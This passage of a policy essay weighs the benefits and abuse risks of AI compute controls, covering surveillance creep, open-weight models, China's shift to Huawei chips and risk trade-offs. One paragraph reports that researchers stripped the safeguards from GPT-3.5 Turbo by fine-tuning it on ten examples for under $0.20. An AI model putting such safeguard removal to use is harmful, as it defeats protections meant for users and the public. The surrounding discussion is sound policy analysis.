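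Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. A few people would use one, and punishing them afterwards would not restore the destroyed cities. Governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to intervene before an attack, and some form of global governance would have to prevent any country from opting out. Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology will appear, and he acknowledges that governments could abuse the surveillance.

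Compute controls need much less surveillance than this, because they cover data centres rather than people. But they work only while training a dangerous model requires a data centre. If developers keep halving the compute they need every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 H100s running for a month to train today would take about ten H100s running for a month in less than seven years. The government would then have to extend the control to very small computer systems or let the model spread. Compute controls therefore mainly give people time to build defences.

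The economist Bryan Caplan explained in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why a world government set up to prevent global dangers might be worse than the dangers themselves. People under totalitarian rule could see that other countries were freer and richer, which weakened their governments. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours and might last much longer. This is a good reason not to give one body control of the world's chips, but a weaker argument against reporting rules in a single country.

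In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the assumption that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever people decide. If a government is strong enough to watch everyone, it can presumably stop a few companies from building the technology. That is a reason to limit the largest AI training runs rather than put the public under surveillance.

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that complex, interdependent systems can collapse even if no one invents a technology that destroys civilization by default. A shut-off in every AI chip would make that danger worse, because a single stolen key could disable many systems at once.

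### Powers that ownership alone does not give

Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it can't stop a competitor from renting chips from Microsoft. A government that issued operating licences could stop that competitor everywhere. A control can therefore give someone a power that no owner of compute has, even if compute would be just as concentrated without controls.

Governments also stretch powers they gain in an emergency. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006 the National Security Agency used that provision to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013. In 2015, nine years after the agency began using the provision this way, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never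 authorised the bulk collection, and Congress ended the programme.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 paper by Vipra, which expects hardware controls on AI to expand in a similar way. A government that favoured particular companies could use these controls to shut down the ordinary business of those companies' competitors. The June order against Anthropic's models had already applied an older export law to a new target.

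### Spreading power by publishing models

Another way to reduce the concentration of power is to let people download models and run them on their own computers. Few countries have the chips to train advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count of "cloud regions", the groups of data centres from which cloud companies serve customers. Only 30 countries had a cloud region with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, and all other countries had 52. A government without such chips can still run a small open model on ordinary servers.

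According to the paper, restrictions on open models would push people towards unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation, where officials would see less. Some evidence suggests that bans are hard to enforce. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But companies' difficulty in keeping staff off public chatbots is weak evidence that governments could not stop a developer from publishing a very large model.

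The paper also points out that closed models are not necessarily safe. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. But OpenAI could change or withdraw that service in response, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

Open models spread the ability to use AI more than the ability to build it. A university with 100 H100s could run the same open model as OpenAI, but OpenAI could run about 17,000 times as many copies. The university would also depend on another developer to publish the next model. Open models therefore protect users from suddenly losing access to AI better than they protect a country from a group with enormous amounts of compute.

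*The Open-Weight Paradox* supports some compute controls. It proposes that chips record large training runs, that the most capable models run only on approved hardware, and that chips be restricted if they miss regular check-ins. Several parties would have to authorise enforcement, and auditors could examine a log of every action. These protections are sensible, but someone who can run a model only on approved hardware depends on whoever approves that hardware. For the most capable models, the proposal would give up much of the freedom that makes open models attractive.

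### How quickly buyers find substitutes

Abuse of compute controls might be self-limiting if it drove customers away. China is the best test, because US controls have given it a strong reason to replace American chips since October 2022. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Its share was down to 55% by 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*). In the first half of 2026 it was 34%, and Huawei's was 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

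Part of this change came from Beijing, which encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips even after Washington allowed H200 sales. China also still seems to have less compute than it wants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. Chinese companies probably wouldn't risk using smuggled chips if domestic ones were good and plentiful enough.

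Market shares are based on the number of chips, and Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. He forecast that Huawei would make about a million AI chips in 2026, with less than 3% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia would make that year. Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half, so his forecast of the number of chips looks about right or slightly low. He expects the gap in computing power to grow, because export controls also keep China from buying the best chipmaking machines. Li reported in July that Nvidia still led in chips for training the most advanced models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026).

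Software also slows the change. Most developers use tools built around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another chip can mean rewriting code. Huawei has made its platform open-source and released a plug-in that runs standard AI code on its chips. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) finds real progress but says Chinese developers still report serious problems with Huawei's software.

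Customers can change models much more easily than chips. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports that Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June and said its costs fell by about 95%. In early November, Chinese models handled 55% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Open models accounted for only 4% of American companies' total spending on models, and 89% of that 4% went to Chinese developers, though spending understates the use of Chinese open models because they are cheap.

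The substitutes are also somewhat less capable. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This lag may not matter to a company that summarises documents, but it could matter a great deal to one that defends computer networks against the newest attacks.

Europe is further behind. It makes essential chipmaking equipment, but Bruegel says it has no AI chip designer of global significance and no equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were twice as fast as an H100, the five would together match about a million H100s, well below what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The gigafactories would make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies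 but would probably still need American chips. This helps explain why European officials responded to the June order by asking Washington for guarantees.

Switching chip suppliers can also replace one government's control with another's. A company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei avoids US export licensing but becomes dependent on a supplier that Beijing can influence. Competition between the two governments gives buyers in other countries some choice, but not a Chinese company whose own government decides which chips it may import.

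Even where substitution succeeds, it is far too slow to protect someone who has just been cut off. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 34% in about three and a half years, losing on average a quarter of its remaining value each year. At that rate, it would have fallen by little more than one percentage point in the 18 days that the June order lasted. The prospect of substitution gives a government that wants to keep its influence for decades a reason to use it sparingly, but it matters much less to a leader who is about to lose power or who expects AI to settle a rivalry within months.

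### The facts in dispute

Many supporters of compute controls accept that officials would sometimes abuse them. Their disagreement with opponents depends heavily on how dangerous advanced AI is. Suppose a control would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but create a 1% risk of an equally bad tyranny. If the risk of catastrophe started at 4%, the control would lower the total risk to about 3%, but if it started at 1%, the control would raise the total to about 1.5%. Nobody can measure either risk well, and surveys of AI researchers show only what they believe.

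The two sides also disagree about how concentrated compute would be without controls, which is easier to study. If the five leading developers doubled their share of the world's AI compute while open models fell further behind, exclusive access and the lack of any outside check on those companies would become more serious dangers. Competition would do more to limit those companies' power if open models stayed about four months behind and more companies could train models as good as the leaders'.

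Finally, they disagree about whether institutions can restrain a controller. Beijing held up chip sales that Washington wanted, and a court ruled against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, though another upheld part of it. But Commerce lifted the June order before any judge had ruled on it. More evidence will come soon, as foreign data centres with large Chinese customers apply for licences under the November 2026 rule on remote access. If Commerce treats similar operators alike and explains its refusals, it would suggest that officials can run a broad control fairly. If operators start offering to invest in the United States to get licences, the opponents will have a much stronger case.
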